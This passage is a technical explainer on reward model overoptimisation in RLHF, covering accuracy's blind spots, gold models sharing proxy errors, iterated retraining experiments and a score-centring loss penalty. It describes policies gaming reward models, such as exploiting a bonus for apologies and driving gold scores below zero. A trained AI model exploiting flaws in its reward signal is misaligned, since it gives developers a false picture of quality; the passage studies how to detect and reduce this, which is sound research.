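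### Why benchmark accuracy can miss the difference

Accuracy gives every comparison the same weight, but optimisation searches for the response with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. In randomly chosen comparisons, this flaw would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n sampling would pick a flawed response 1.6% of the time at n = 16, 23% at n = 256 and 63% at n = 1,000.

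Accuracy also ignores how large the margins are. Two reward models that rank every test pair the same way have identical accuracy, even if one gives a huge bonus to a particular phrase. Training a policy against that model reinforces the phrase much more strongly.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained against it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies, and how well accuracy predicted policy performance depended on how accuracy was measured. The results from Malik and colleagues (2025) and Raychev and colleagues (2026), described earlier, also show that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy.

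Hong and colleagues cite a finding from RM-Bench that accuracy on the Hard comparisons correlated best with how well the trained policy performed, while the correlation for Easy accuracy was close to zero. A schedule that raises average accuracy only by improving Easy accuracy may therefore not improve the policy.

### Errors shared with the gold model

A gold model can miss overoptimisation if it makes the same mistakes as the proxy. This is more likely when both start from the same base model, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to share errors.

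A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a proxy's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: true quality (variance 1), an error it shares with the gold model (variance 0.5) and an error of its own (variance 0.5). Choosing responses by proxy score raises each part in proportion to its variance. When the proxy score rises by 2, true quality rises by 1 and the shared error by 0.5. The gold score, which includes both, therefore rises by 1.5 and overstates the real improvement by half.

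This can also bias a comparison of schedules. A schedule that leaves the proxy closer to its base model may preserve more of the errors it shares with the gold model. The schedule would then get better gold scores for keeping those errors and look more robust than it is. Using a gold model from another family or adding a second gold model reduces this risk. People should also compare a sample of responses from several points on the curve, particularly around the peak.

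### Retraining on the policy's new responses

As a policy improves, its responses become less like those in the reward model's training data. A direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the new responses and retrain the reward model on them.

About once a week for five weeks, Bai and colleagues used their latest policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

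The new comparisons were harder. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original language model, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on those from the trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to earlier ones, but it also had about 20% more training data and better settings.

A controlled experiment removed both differences. One reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons from the original language model, and the other on the same number split evenly between the original model, best-of-n sampling and the trained policies. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters independently of the amount of data. The experiment didn't test the effect of order, because the new comparisons were mixed with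 the old ones.

Retraining did not make the scores fully reliable, because the policies' win rates with crowdworkers still did not match the reward model's predictions as training went on. Bai and colleagues expected the new data to improve calibration at high scores, but accuracy on the three sources can't be used to confirm that it did.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and reward models mostly of 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new reward model trained on the results for five passes. A policy then trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every setup with eight seeds.

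They varied which comparisons the reward model used and where the policy started.

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled | Highest gold scores |
| | Equal sample from every round, 1,000 in total | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
| | Newest round only | Much better than a single round of training |
| Policy's start | Original fine-tuned policy | Most robust |
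| | Weights partway between the last round's start and end | Steady improvement, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
| | Last round's policy | Did not recover after overoptimising |

With one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed positive with every method of choosing comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from its original weights. Pooling helped most between 50 and 200 nats.

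Much of the advantage of pooling comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two had 1,000 each. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the first round may have been weak mainly because it had so little data. Comparing the equal sample with the newest round is fairer because they are the same size, and the difference between them was small.

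Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores or their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither clearly improved on using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. Both score-based methods require running every reward model during policy training.

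Restarting the policy each round worked best because mistakes from the previous round did not carry over. When each round began with the previous policy, a badly overoptimised policy generated the next round's training responses and was also the starting point for further training. Its responses had also become less varied, which left less room to improve. The average gold score of these policies did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

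Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four in every setup. Some of it was not visible in the average scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, rescaled to the same mean and variance, and found that they still moved apart at high KL divergence in every round. The models were very small, so larger ones might need a different number of rounds.

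Both studies accumulated data across rounds but trained each new reward model from the same starting checkpoint rather than the previous round's weights, so neither trained a reward model in stages. Restarting is a reasonable default, given the harm Ash and Adams found from warm starts. A developer who still wants to continue training, to save computation, could compare three runs with equal numbers of steps: a fresh start on the pooled data, continued training on the pooled data, and continued training on only the new comparisons.

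Some researchers update the reward model while the policy trains instead of waiting for the next round. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this. The policy's internal activations differed clearly between overoptimised and normal responses, so the researchers designed a reward model that uses these activations to adapt as the policy changes. This model could react faster than a weekly round of labelling, but activations alone don't show which of two new responses people would prefer.

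### A penalty that needs no new stage

Before adding a stage to make a reward model more robust, a developer should see what a change to the loss can do. Hong and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes the lengths of the network's final activation vectors vary too much, which produces extreme scores on unfamiliar responses. They add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = L_preference + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

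They intend the penalty to limit extreme scores, but it acts on the average, so scores of +10 and −10 in the same batch cancel out. Over many random batches of B comparisons, its expected value is

μ² + Var(s) / (4B)

where μ is the overall average score and s is the sum of the two scores in a comparison. The penalty therefore discourages the model from scoring both responses to a prompt very high or very low. It puts no direct limit on the margin, so it works differently from label smoothing. In their experiments, it did make the activation lengths vary less and kept them more consistent on unfamiliar data.

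To test robustness, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labelled by a gold model. The ordinary reward models were much less accurate at ranking responses from language models absent from the training data. On new prompts, their rank correlation with the gold model (Kendall's τ) was 0.705 for familiar language models and 0.587 for unfamiliar ones. The penalty improved agreement with the gold model in all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and language models. A different loss that pushed scores further apart reduced accuracy.

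A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was then trained against 3-billion-parameter reward models. The gold score stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the penalty.

To test on realistic data, they trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the Skywork comparisons with different values of λ. The table gives the models' accuracy on RM-Bench.

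| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but Hard accuracy rose by 7.9 points and Easy accuracy fell by 6.5. The model apparently came to rely less on style, much as it did when Wang and colleagues reweighted the training comparisons in *Patterning in Practice*.

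The policy trained with λ = 0.001 wrote responses about 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model (1,337 against 2,180 on AlpacaEval 2's length measure). Its length-corrected win rate was slightly higher, at 9.02% against 8.41%. The ordinary reward model was Skywork's public release, so other differences in training could explain some of these results.

Retraining adds information about responses the reward model has never seen, but each round needs new labels. The penalty needs no labels and almost no extra computation, but it can't teach the model which unfamiliar responses people prefer. No one seems to have compared the two directly or tested them together. Because the penalty is easy to add, a study that credits a training schedule with better robustness should also include a shuffled run with the penalty.
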